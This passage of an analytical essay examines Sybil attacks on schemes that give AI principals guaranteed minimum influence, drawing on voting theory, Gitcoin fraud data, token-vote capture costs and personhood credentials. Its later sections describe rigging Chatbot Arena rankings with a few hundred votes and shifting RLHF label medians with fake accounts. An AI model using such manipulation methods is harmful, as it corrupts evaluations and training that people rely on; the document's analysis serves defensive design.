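Later work has refined these results without finding a way around them. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* (Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar, 2025) shows that constrained equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both a strong form of merging-proofness and a condition called contraction independence. *Merging-splitting-proofness in financial systems* (Calleja Cortés and Llerena Garrés, 2026) finds that, in networks of financial obligations, splitting-proofness conflicts with basic requirements such as the limited liability of shareholders. That conflict is a warning for AI systems whose principals are companies, though financial obligations are very different from influence over an AI.

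### A floor on a closed list

All the attacks so far depend on adding names to the register. Ju and colleagues first consider a fixed list of at least three parties, who can transfer stake to one another but cannot bring in anyone new. They ask which rules prevent every group from raising its combined award by such transfers. If the rule also pays out the full amount and keeps awards within reasonable bounds, the answer is any rule that gives each party a set amount and divides the remainder in proportion to stake:

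award of party i = Aᵢ + (stake of i ÷ total stake) × (amount to divide − the sum of all the set amounts).

The set amounts can vary with the total stake and the amount to divide, but not with how the stake is distributed. With a few further conditions, including equal treatment of equal parties and awards that scale with the amount to divide, the formula becomes

share of party i = α/n + (1 − α) × (stake of i ÷ total stake),

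where n is the number of parties and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and n = 10, this is the fixed-pool floor from the ten-principal example, with base weight playing the part of stake. The fixed-amount floor of 0.02 gives identical weights for as long as the list has ten names.

Two principals can't increase their total by transferring stake between themselves, because each receives a set amount for being on the list and the rest of their total depends only on their combined stake. For example, two principals with base weights of 0.1 each receive a set amount of 0.02 plus 0.08 for their stake, or 0.20 together. If one transfers its entire stake to the other, they receive 0.02 and 0.18, which is still 0.20.

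Ju and colleagues show that the set amounts must be removed once parties can create new identities. If the rule still pays out everything and never gives a negative award, it must divide proportionally. The floor is the same whether or not parties can create identities, so its vulnerability comes from open registration.

Some kinds of floor are unsafe even with a closed list. Ju and colleagues give the example of an estate of 6 and claims of 1, 3 and 3, for which the constrained equal awards rule pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The first two creditors now receive 4 in total instead of 3.5, so a side payment can leave both better off.

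The hard minimum studied by Robinson and Herbster, which raises only the parties below it, has the same flaw. In the ten-principal example, one principal can give its base weight of 0.1 to another, and the system then raises the giver's weight from zero to 0.02. After the others' contributions, the two together hold 0.216 instead of 0.20. On a closed list the plain formula is safer, although the hard minimum seemed harder to exploit by opening accounts.

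A closed list also leaves two problems unsolved. A principal can still pay someone already on the list to follow its instructions, and then controls that person's minimum as well as its own. Transfers between the two don't increase their total, but the principal can gain this control without one. The other problem is drift when the system repeatedly applies a floor to its own results. Ju and colleagues consider a requirement for cases where the amount to divide turns out smaller than expected: treating the earlier awards as the new claims should give the same result as dividing the smaller amount by the original claims. Of the mixtures in the second formula, only pure proportional division and pure equal division satisfy it.

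### Voting under false names

Some systems might settle disagreements by voting instead of adding up weighted utilities. If each identity gets one vote, that vote is its floor, and together the floors account for all the influence. The results for voting are worse than those for division, partly because votes record only which options people prefer, not how strongly they prefer them.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) studies rules that have this property, ignore voters' names, treat all options alike (neutrality), and never reward a voter for staying away (participation). The rules may use chance. Conitzer proves that every such rule has the following form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the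 same one, that option wins, and if any voters disagree, a coin flip decides.

Suppose a voting rule for two options, A and B, gives no one a reason to vote under false names or to abstain. Once A has a supporter, another vote for A cannot raise its chances, since otherwise the existing supporter could gain by casting that vote under a false name. Nor can it lower A's chances, since a new supporter would then stay at home. A hundred votes for A therefore have the same effect as one. Against a single vote for B, the result must be the same as in a one-to-one tie, which a neutral rule decides by a coin flip.

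With three options, the one that nearly all voters rank first can be less likely to win than another. Suppose 99 voters rank the options A, B, C and one ranks them B, C, A. If the rule always draws a pair, A wins with probability one third and B with probability one half, because the one dissenter blocks A in both pairs that include it, while everyone prefers B to C.

Conitzer's definition of false-name-proofness covers voters who cast several different ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, use a weaker definition that covers only voters who submit the same ballot repeatedly. They prove that even under this definition, no deterministic rule can satisfy false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality on the universal domain, where voters may rank the options in any order without ties.

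In their proof, a duplicate ballot must not change the result, because the voter would otherwise gain by either sending or withholding it. Voters' names therefore make no difference either. Now suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Swapping the labels of the two options turns each ballot into the other, so the pair of ballots stays the same. The rule must then choose the same winner, but neutrality requires the winner to change.

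Ordinary majority rule has this problem too, but only at an exact tie, which is rare in a large electorate and easy to settle with a coin toss. The result is serious because of the first half of the proof. If duplicates have no effect, a vote of 99 to 1 is equivalent to a vote of 1 to 1, so every contested choice between two options is a tie.

### Assumptions a designer could give up

The most direct way to avoid rewarding splitting is to restrict registration or to stop promising a minimum to parties with no stake. The theorems also rest on less obvious assumptions, and dropping some of these makes a limited guarantee possible.

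One assumption in these proofs is that the system hands out a fixed total. Suppose it could instead leave some weight with a default objective that belongs to no principal, and each identity's minimum depended only on the number of identities. For a second identity to gain its owner nothing, the minimum would have to fall by at least half each time an identity was added. A minimum of 0.2 for a single identity would be at most 0.0004 for ten. Anyone could then sabotage the other principals by registering a false identity, which would at least halve their minimums. If the designer also wants to discourage merging, leaving weight with the default doesn't help. Chen and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger condition against merging, the only remaining rules reduce every proportional share by the same factor.

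Voting rules can also give up equal treatment of change and the status quo. A rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone votes for change is immune to false names, because one objection is already enough to block the change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti discuss a version for decisions with separate items, which adopts either every item that at least one voter wants or only the items that all voters want. Each voter then has guaranteed influence that a second identity cannot increase.

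These item-by-item rules work if a voter's opinion of each item doesn't depend on which others the rule adopts. That condition fails for a tenant who wants either a car charger or a heat pump, but not both because the wiring couldn't support them together. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule has all the properties they require if voters can have any preferences over combinations. Those properties include treating the items alike and using only each voter's favourite combination. Vetoes may suit a couple with a household robot, but they are impractical with thousands of principals because somebody will object to almost anything.

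Finally, extra votes may cost something. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) suppose that each voter has one free vote and pays c for each extra one. Getting the preferred of two options is worth 1 to the voter. When both options have support, the best rule lets the leading option win with a probability of ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to 1. An extra vote then never raises a voter's chance of getting the preferred option by more than the vote costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to one wins with a probability of 0.8. As the electorate grows, close results become rarer, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1.

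This result depends on voters not coordinating their purchases of false votes. If the count is two against two and both supporters of A agree to buy one more vote each, A's chances rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Each supporter gains 0.3 and pays 0.15, whereas a supporter who bought one extra vote alone would only break even. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that withstands such agreements, but it is much less responsive. With c at 0.1 and each voter favouring A with a probability between one third and two thirds, it chooses against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

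## Measured gains from false identities in token votes, quadratic funding and AI feedback

No deployed AI system has been confirmed to give its principals a guaranteed minimum influence, so the closest measurements come from online communities that vote or distribute money under rules favouring small holders. Under these rules, the first unit of stake in each account counts the most, so holders can gain by splitting their stake across several accounts. A guaranteed minimum is an extreme version of such a rule, because an account gets the minimum without holding any stake.

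Quadratic voting, the best-known rule of this type, applies the square-root rule from the previous section to votes. In the version blockchain communities use, an account holding w tokens casts √w votes, so one account with 10,000 tokens casts 100. If its owner splits those tokens equally among 100 accounts, each casts 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, dividing a holding equally among n accounts multiplies its votes by √n.

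### One gift of 100 or a hundred gifts of 1

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, applied the same idea to grants. Members of the public give money to projects they value, and a sponsor tops up the gifts. If a project receives gifts c₁ to cₙ, its total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under quadratic funding, a single gift of 100 produces funding of (√100)² = 100, so the sponsor adds nothing. The same 100 given as 100 gifts of 1 produces 100² = 10,000, of which the sponsor pays 9,900. In general, a sum that arrives as n equal gifts is multiplied by n. The match is meant to correct for free-riding, in which people give too little to projects that benefit each of them slightly. Buterin and his co-authors prove that the formula leads to the best level of funding if contributors act independently and the sponsor can tell them apart. If the sponsor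 can't tell them apart, one person with 100 accounts can collect the 9,900.

Sponsors have limited budgets, so the paper also offers a capped version:

funding = α × (sum of the square roots)² + (1 − α) × (sum of the gifts).

Suppose α is 0.1 and one person poses as 20 people, giving x to her own project under each name. Buterin and colleagues calculate that the project receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x, double the 20x she gave. They conclude that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, or 10 in this case. But they leave out the formula's second term, which adds 18x and brings the total to 58x. The profit from n identities is then α × n(n − 1) × x. A smaller α reduces this profit, but fraud is still profitable from the second identity onwards.

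The paper treats collusion among real people separately from fraud, because colluders can cheat one another. In its example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project of their own and share the proceeds, so each receives about $10,000. A member who gives nothing still receives about $9,800 and saves $1,000, so everyone has a reason to defect. One person who owns all 100 accounts has no partners who could defect. Buterin and colleagues therefore call fraud "the simpler and more devastating of the issues" and say that quadratic funding can't work unless someone controls fraud. They recommend identity verification, audits of small groups that attract large matches, and penalties much larger than the sums stolen.

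### Five rounds at Gitcoin

The Gitcoin platform has used quadratic funding to support open-source software, mostly for the Ethereum blockchain. Its sponsors provide a fixed pool for each round. When the formula calls for more than the pool contains, Gitcoin scales all the matches down by the same factor (Pasquini 2020, *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*). In rounds 7 and 8, the main categories reached that limit in less than four days. Once a category reaches it, any match that a false account attracts comes out of other projects' matches, just as a splitter's gain under a fixed-pool floor comes from the other principals.

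The table covers five rounds in 2021 and 2022. The estimates of how many donors really were Sybils come from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, and the other figures from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*.

| Round | Donors flagged as Sybils | Estimated true share of Sybil donors | Donations flagged | Donated money flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5% | 6% | 7% | no figure |
| 12 | 30% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
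| 13 | 12% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 14 | 36% | 22% | 28% | 19% |
| 15 | 23% | no figure | 33% | 17% |

Gitcoin flagged accounts using human judgement, fixed rules and a machine-learning model. It estimated the true Sybil share by having people review random samples, so the estimate also depends on what reviewers found suspicious. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) put the true share in round 12 at 2.6 times that of the round before, with a range from 1.6 to 5.1. Changes between rounds also partly reflect changes in detection, since Gitcoin replaced its model in round 15.

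The flagged accounts made smaller donations, and more of them, than other accounts did, much as the formula would lead one to expect. Dividing Gitcoin's totals for round 15 gives an average flagged donation of $1.45, compared with $3.49 for the rest, and about 17 donations per flagged donor, compared with 10. When Gitcoin excluded the flagged accounts from the matching calculation, 236 projects gained at least $100 each and 59 lost at least that much. This fits Gitcoin's explanation that a few bad actors were taking money from many projects. Its investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that together had about $250,000 in matching funds.

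Gitcoin calls the matching money that Sybil accounts would redirect a "fraud tax". *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimates it at 0.61% of funding in round 11. Gitcoin reported $879,000 for round 14 and $285,000 for round 15. Gitcoin says it prevented these amounts from being diverted, so they don't include what attackers took through undetected accounts. In round 9, Gitcoin paid the fraud tax itself so that no project received less than it expected.

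Many of the round 14 accounts belonged to people who hoped the projects would later give free tokens to past donors, a practice known as an airdrop. They opened several accounts to collect the tokens several times, not to get money from the matching pool, but Gitcoin noted that this has the same effect on the pool as a deliberate attack.

Detection also hurt honest donors. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 were Sybils. If that estimate is right, at least 6,100 honest donors, more than one in six, lost their influence over the matches. Gitcoin attributed the excess partly to a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in round 13 to 3,000. The cut saved it between $10,000 and $15,000.

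Other countermeasures applied before the donation. Donors could link accounts from services such as GitHub, Google and BrightID, and each link increased their donations' effect on the match, from 50% of the standard effect up to 150%. Gitcoin then introduced Passport, which collects this evidence of identity in one place. By round 18, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users had to submit at least one social media account and pay some tokens.

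Gitcoin's detection team warned against relying on strict checks alone. It imagined 100 players, 20 of them fake. If only 20 players complete every check and another 20 complete some, the system shuts out 60 players to keep out 20 fakes. Detection might instead remove 15 players, two of them by mistake, and miss seven fakes. The numbers are invented and the team was defending its own budget, but the trade-off is real, and a designer of floors would face it too.

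Neither approach catches friends who support one another. Pasquini found that for every ten contributions project teams made to other projects, they received at least two back from the teams they had supported. Some of this support may be sincere, and all of it could come from real people with one account each.

### Buying a majority in a token vote

Supporters of quadratic voting have argued that transaction fees make it impractical to spread tokens over thousands of accounts. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) test this claim for decentralised autonomous organisations, whose token holders vote on how to use funds held on a blockchain. Anyone can open a new account, or wallet, and nothing links it to its owner.

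Their attacker has a budget of a tokens and wants as many votes as possible. Setting up the attack costs a fixed p. Each wallet costs s to fill and v to vote from, and must hold at least m tokens. A wallet with balance w casts f(w) votes, where f can be any function of the balance.

Suppose that a wallet holding m tokens casts f(m) votes, where f(m) is greater than zero. Without fees, an attacker with budget a can fill a/m such wallets, rounded down, and cast f(m) votes from each. Doubling the budget buys about twice as many wallets and votes. The same pattern holds with fees s and v, which only raise the price of a wallet from m to m + s + v. So no rule of this type can stop a rich attacker's votes from growing at least in proportion to wealth. This result goes further than the earlier proofs about splitting, which mostly assumed that new identities were free.

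For rules that give large balances fewer votes per token, Bennett and colleagues also work out the best attack. The attacker should divide the tokens equally, since moving a token from a fuller wallet to an emptier one always gains votes. If c = s + v is the total fee per wallet, a wallet with balance x yields f(x)/(x + c) votes for each token spent, and the attacker picks the x that makes this largest. Under quadratic voting the best balance turns out to equal the fee, so half the money goes on fees, and the attack yields

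(a − p) ÷ (2√c) votes.

For example, if the fee is 0.01 tokens per wallet and there is no setup cost, an attacker with 100 tokens can put 0.01 tokens in each of 5,000 wallets and cast 500 votes, compared with 10 votes from a single wallet holding all 100 tokens. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes. A fee that rose with each additional wallet could stop the attack, but the organisation would need to know which wallets had the same owner.

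Bennett and colleagues then replayed 50 past proposals, the ten most recent as of April 2026 from each of five organisations: ENS (a naming service), Compound (a lending service), Uniswap (an exchange), and Arbitrum and ZKsync (networks built on top of Ethereum). For each proposal, they converted the balances of everyone who had voted into votes under each rule and calculated what it would cost an attacker to match the total. They used the fees and token prices of the time and assumed zero setup cost.

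| Organisation | Average cost, one token one vote | Average cost, quadratic voting with splitting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472-fold |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820-fold |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172-fold |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006-fold |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039-fold |

Rules that favour small balances more strongly did worse. When votes grew with the fourth root of the balance, the cost of matching Uniswap's voters fell by a factor of more than 229,000, to about $1,300.

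The reductions compare two voting rules, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting tokens among wallets. To measure that effect, Bennett and colleagues put the $74,900 into a single wallet under quadratic voting, where it produced 1/259 of the votes needed. Because votes grow with the square root of the balance, an attacker with one wallet would need about 259² times as much money, or roughly $5 billion. By this rough calculation from averages, quadratic voting would have made Uniswap about 17 times more expensive to capture than one token, one vote if everyone had been limited to one wallet, but without that limit it made the attack about 4,000 times cheaper. The same figures imply an attack with roughly 130,000 wallets, each holding less than 30 cents' worth of tokens.

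These results come from simulating the attack on real voting records, and the holders had cast those votes under a different rule. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the honest votes fixed, whereas a visible attack might bring out more defenders and raise its cost. They think the discount is too large for this to matter much.

Defenders could also split their own holdings, which would matter more. If Uniswap's voters kept $100 in each wallet, which would cost them about 0.3% of their tokens in fees, the attack would cost around $32 million. The discount therefore shrinks as honest voters spread their tokens across more wallets, just as a fixed-pool floor pushes participants to compete by adding accounts.

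Bennett and colleagues suggest combining quadratic voting with another test. For example, a proposal could need a majority in both a quadratic vote and a vote with one vote per token. Splitting tokens among false identities would then help only in the quadratic vote.

A closed list of voters prevents wallet splitting but not deals between voters. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies a programme run by the blockchain network Optimism, in which selected members divide rewards among projects. Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each under quadratic voting and care about different projects. If each voter puts all their tokens on their own project, each project gets √100 = 10 votes. If each voter puts 50 tokens on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes, a gain of 41% without any false identities. The floor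 formula for a closed list in the previous section doesn't reward such trades, because it adds stakes without taking square roots.

### AI systems that learn from many people

Some AI developers use public votes to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, and the platform ranks the models from these votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred dishonest votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could raise a model's position in a simulation built on about 1.7 million past votes.

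Min and colleagues counted votes, not identities, and one user can cast many votes. Identities still matter because a limit on votes per user works only as well as the platform can tell users apart. Min and colleagues told the platform about the problem in September 2024 and used votes recorded up to January 2025. They also tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed. Their result describes the system of that period and does not establish how easily someone could move the ranking today.

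Public feedback can also change a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people known as labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labelers want different things and answer strategically. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

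They show that two existing methods fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. But a strategyproof method, which gives full protection, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one labeler or always choose between the same two options.

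As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeler's preferences separately and take the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Under an added assumption about which behaviours the model can learn, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons, and the result approaches the best possible one if the number of labelers also grows.

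This protects against false answers but not false identities, because the number of labelers is fixed throughout. Suppose nine labelers want a model's formality set at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The median is 5, and the labeler who wants 9 can't raise it by asking for 100. But if that labeler registers eight more accounts that all ask for 9, the median of the 17 answers is 9, because whoever controls a majority of the accounts can set the median.

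*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies a related problem, in which training data contains many near-copies of the same answer, whether by accident or because someone put them there. This differs from a Sybil attack because the copies are of answers rather than participants. The paper proves that the standard training method can learn noticeably different preferences when near-copies are added, and proposes a version that gives less weight to answers resembling many others. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the new one.

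The copies in this work are answers, and fifty rewordings of one answer add little information, so a developer can safely count them for less. But fifty accounts with the same opinion may belong to one person or to fifty people who agree, and counting them for less would be unfair in the second case.

### Applying the results to floors

The lower bound in Bennett and colleagues' theorem applies to floors with little change. The number of minimums a principal can buy is its budget divided by the price of an identity. If an AI system's identities cost 28 cents each, about the fee per wallet implied by the Uniswap figures, $100 would buy 357. In the ten-principal example, the splitter would hold 97.5% of the fixed pool and have a weight of about 0.275. Under the fixed amount, it could buy all 40 free places for about $11.

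The 4,000-fold reduction doesn't carry over to a guaranteed floor, because it arises from quadratic voting shrinking the votes of large honest holders, and a floor leaves most of the influence in proportion to base weight. A token vote is also all or nothing, so an attacker who narrowly wins can take an organisation's entire treasury. With a floor, a fixed pool limits what an attacker can gain by splitting, as long as the system keeps its record of base weights separate.

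Gitcoin's figures also can't be used to predict how many principals would split into several identities. A false donor on Gitcoin could turn matching funds into cash, whereas influence over an AI system may be worth a great deal to one principal and almost nothing to another. The airdrop hunters are still relevant, because people may register extra identities for reasons unrelated to influence. If 22% of the identities in a register were false, as Gitcoin estimated for round 14, each honest identity's share of a fixed pool would be 22% smaller than if there were no false identities. Removing suspects with round 14's accuracy would restore most of that loss for the honest principals who remained, but more than one in six honest principals would lose their entire minimum.

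## The view that floors belong to verified persons

Gitcoin mostly looked for false donors among accounts it had already admitted. A stricter approach is to verify people before admitting them and give each person exactly one floor. The main argument for this is that human beings are the ones a floor should protect. A person whose interests are left out of decisions is harmed directly, whereas a company's loss of influence matters because of how it affects the owners, staff and customers. People are also hard to multiply, because a script can't create them. The floor also doesn't depend on wealth, whereas dividing influence in proportion to stake resists splitting but gives nothing to a person with no stake.

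The theory of division also supports this view. Ju and colleagues found that equal fixed amounts are safe from transfers of stake when the list of parties is closed, but unsafe once a party can add names. A register of verified persons changes as people are born, die and sign up late, but no principal can add names to it at will, which a Sybil attack requires. In the ten-principal example, the splitter who reached a weight of 0.19 or 0.28 with eleven accounts would stay at 0.10, because ten of the accounts would fail the check. In the Uniswap figures, capture was cheaper under quadratic voting than under ordinary token voting only because nothing limited voters to one wallet each.

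Equal shares for persons also appear in proposals for AI markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider markets where AI agents bargain for their users. They worry that users with more capable agents will get better deals, and suggest giving every user the same initial amount of a special currency, which the agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal funds. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

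An equal grant of money is a kind of floor, and a user who signs up twice collects it twice. A market that gives such grants therefore needs proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account in the system. Even then, a grant protects a user less than a guaranteed weight does, because the user can spend it all badly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively with the same money, and that people without agents would need some additional mechanism.

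### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains how a service could check that each user is a distinct person without learning who they are. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity.

1. The applicant shows the issuer evidence of being a distinct person, such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't already enrolled this person.
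2. The applicant obtains a pair of matching keys, one public and one private. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and only the applicant knows the private key.
3. To register with a service, the person proves that she holds a private key matching some entry on the list. She uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the service doesn't learn which entry is hers.
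4. Her device combines the credential with the name of the service to compute a string called a nullifier. The same credential always gives the same string for the same service, so the service can refuse a second registration.

Her nullifier is different at another service, and neither service can derive her credential from the nullifier it receives. The two services therefore can't tell from her credential that they share a customer, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

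An AI system with floors would attach each floor to a nullifier and would need to use one service name throughout. If a system that served several cities used a different name in each, one person could register in every city without anyone noticing.

The same credentials could keep AI agents from passing as principals. Adler and colleagues suggest a credential could show that an agent acts for a real person and link several agents to one person without naming that person. On Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 agents, an owner's agents would then all share a single floor.

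Credentials also have to expire, or their holders have to prove periodically that they are still the people who enrolled, because otherwise a stolen or sold credential would work forever. Renewal creates a problem specific to floors. If a renewed credential comes with new keys, it also produces a new nullifier, so the AI system treats the holder as a new person. The holder's old floor must end when the old credential does, or each renewal would add another floor.

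Base weights are harder to handle. Bob, whose weight collapsed after a run of red cakes, would like to return as a stranger and get his starting weight back, while Alice would want to keep her record. The system could let people choose to link their old and new entries, and give unlinked newcomers only the floor. Bob would then gain nothing by hiding his past, but real newcomers would start with less influence than the first members did.

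### One person with several issuers

This design limits each person to one credential per issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, because a sole issuer could dictate terms and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. They accept that a service recognising three issuers might then give one person three accounts, because their main concern is large-scale deception, and somebody with three accounts can do far less damage than somebody with a hundred.

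Even three credentials make a noticeable difference to a guaranteed minimum. In the ten-principal example, a person with three credentials among nine people with one each has a weight of 0.13 under the fixed-pool floor and about 0.136 under the fixed amount, up from 0.10. If everybody collects three, all ten return to 0.10, so the lasting harm falls on people who can get only one. Suppose five people hold three credentials each and the other five hold one. The pool then guarantees 0.03 to each of the first five and 0.01 to each of the others. A refugee with a single document is likely to be in the second group, even though the floor is meant for people in that position.

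Adler and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the overlap. A service could accept issuers that serve different people, such as states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately with one another whether an applicant has already used it. Neither measure would catch a person who enrols with one issuer by passport and with another by iris scan.

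### Documents, biometrics and vouching

Issuers can recognise a repeat applicant from their documents, biometrics or acquaintances. The comparison below draws mainly on Adler and colleagues.

| Method | How the issuer spots a repeat applicant | How a person might still enrol twice | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | It records that an applicant has used a given document | With documents from two countries, or a forgery | People without papers |
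| Biometrics | It compares an iris, palm or fingerprint with earlier ones | By fooling the scanner, or through a missed match | People whose features the scanner reads poorly, and people who refuse |
| Vouching | Members vouch for newcomers, and the issuer analyses who knows whom | By joining through two separate social circles | People with few connections |

Requiring official documents excludes the most people. According to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Biometrics can reach almost everyone, although accuracy may differ between demographic groups. Vouching is good at showing that a person exists but poor at showing that they haven't already joined, so it may need a second method.

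The systems in use differ greatly in size. Worldcoin, whose World ID relies on a device that scans the iris, announced 6 million signups in July 2024. Proof of Humanity, whose members submit videos and vouch for one another, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. These counts don't measure how often a system enrols the same person twice or wrongly refuses someone, and those error rates matter more to a floor than size does.

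Simple arithmetic shows why error rates become critical as a biometric register grows. Suppose the issuer compares every applicant with everyone already enrolled, and each comparison has a small, independent probability p of finding a match that isn't there. With N people enrolled, the probability of wrongly refusing the next applicant is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is close to p × N as long as that product is small. Take p to be one in a billion, a figure chosen for illustration. With 6 million people enrolled, a new applicant has a 0.6% chance of a wrongful refusal. With 8 billion enrolled, refusal is almost certain. Even if p were one in a trillion, the last of 8 billion applicants would face a risk of 0.8%, and the issuer would have wrongly turned away about 32 million people by then.

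The issuer can reduce wrongful refusals by requiring a closer match before it rejects an applicant as a duplicate, but it will then admit more repeat applicants. Under a fixed pool, either error shifts about one floor's worth of weight, but a duplicate takes a tiny amount from everyone else, while a wrongful refusal takes all of it from one person. That is a reason to accept many duplicates to avoid one wrongful refusal, as long as the system can tolerate the resulting share of false participants.

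This arithmetic leaves out attempts to trick the scanner. Adler and colleagues quote a warning from the US standards agency NIST that published false-match rates don't account for spoofing. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, quote Worldcoin's admission in its white paper that determined attackers may fool or compromise its device.

*Compressed to 0* is mainly about Idena, a blockchain network that verified people without documents or biometrics. It launched in August 2019 and relied on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, in which photos told a coherent story in one arrangement but not in another. In-person gatherings can use the same principle by having everyone enter by a set time, closing the doors, and giving each person one credential on the way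 out.

Idena did well at preventing duplicate accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create false accounts between the launch and May 2022. Based on anecdotal evidence, they believe that an unusually quick person could maintain two accounts or, very rarely, three. They also warn that newer AI models might learn to solve the puzzles, so the result may not hold today.

### Real people under someone else's control

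Idena's trouble came from accounts that belonged to real people and passed every test. Each verified account earned tokens, worth a median of $14 per round of testing, and had a vote on changes to the network. Its designers had foreseen that people might sell their accounts, so the network locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, which cancelled the account, so a seller who kept a copy of the key could do this after the sale. A buyer would also have had to pass the test again every few weeks.

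These measures seem to have discouraged sales, but some operators hired people to keep taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would do this for pay in local currency. An operator in Indonesia turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. Operators held the private keys, and some gave their recruits altered software that hid the keys from them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this practice puppeteering.

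Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts that people ran on their own fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while those in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts. If an AI system had used Idena as its register and reserved a fixed 0.2 of all influence for floors, those three would have held 0.038 of all influence through floors alone, and the 23 together would have held at least 0.08.

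The business was profitable even at low rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who paid those wages for half an hour's work would have spent $0.36 or $1.09 on an account that typically earned $14. The recruits' actual pay is unknown. One operator, in Egypt, shared pictures of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

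The 40% is an inference from transaction records. The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. Accounts within a pool acted simultaneously or one straight after another, and the money flowed to the operator, which suggested that somebody else held the keys. The researchers couldn't tell from these records whether the account holders were exploited or were informed people who preferred to leave the work to a manager. They argued for exploitation partly because nobody seems to have advertised a key-holding service or complained about a bad one. The true share could be higher, because they left out 84 mid-sized pools with a further 21.5% of accounts. Two of the three authors own Idena tokens and one is a founder, so they had unusual access but also an interest in the redesign that followed.

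It hardly matters for a floor whether the recruits understood the arrangement, because one operator directed many accounts either way. Whether an informed volunteer should count as a false identity is a separate question.

There is much less evidence on World ID. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that an ID once cost $30. None of this shows how many accounts were sold.

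Still, the alleged price of $30 suggests that verification can make attacks much more expensive even when some people sell their credentials. At that price, $100 buys three credentials, compared with 357 unverified accounts at 28 cents each. If the sellers weren't already on the register, the splitter in the ten-principal example would hold 4 of 13 places and have a weight of about 0.14, instead of 0.275. On a register of a million honest people, half the pool would cost about $30 million before the purchases pushed up the price, compared with $280,000 at 28 cents each.

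A better scanner would have made no difference at Idena, because a uniqueness check establishes that an applicant is human and hasn't enrolled before, and both were true of the people the operators hired. The problem was the relationship between recruit and operator, which an eye scan, a passport or a list of acquaintances doesn't reveal. Privacy protection makes such relationships even harder to detect, because five hundred recruits have five hundred unrelated nullifiers, just as five hundred independent people do.

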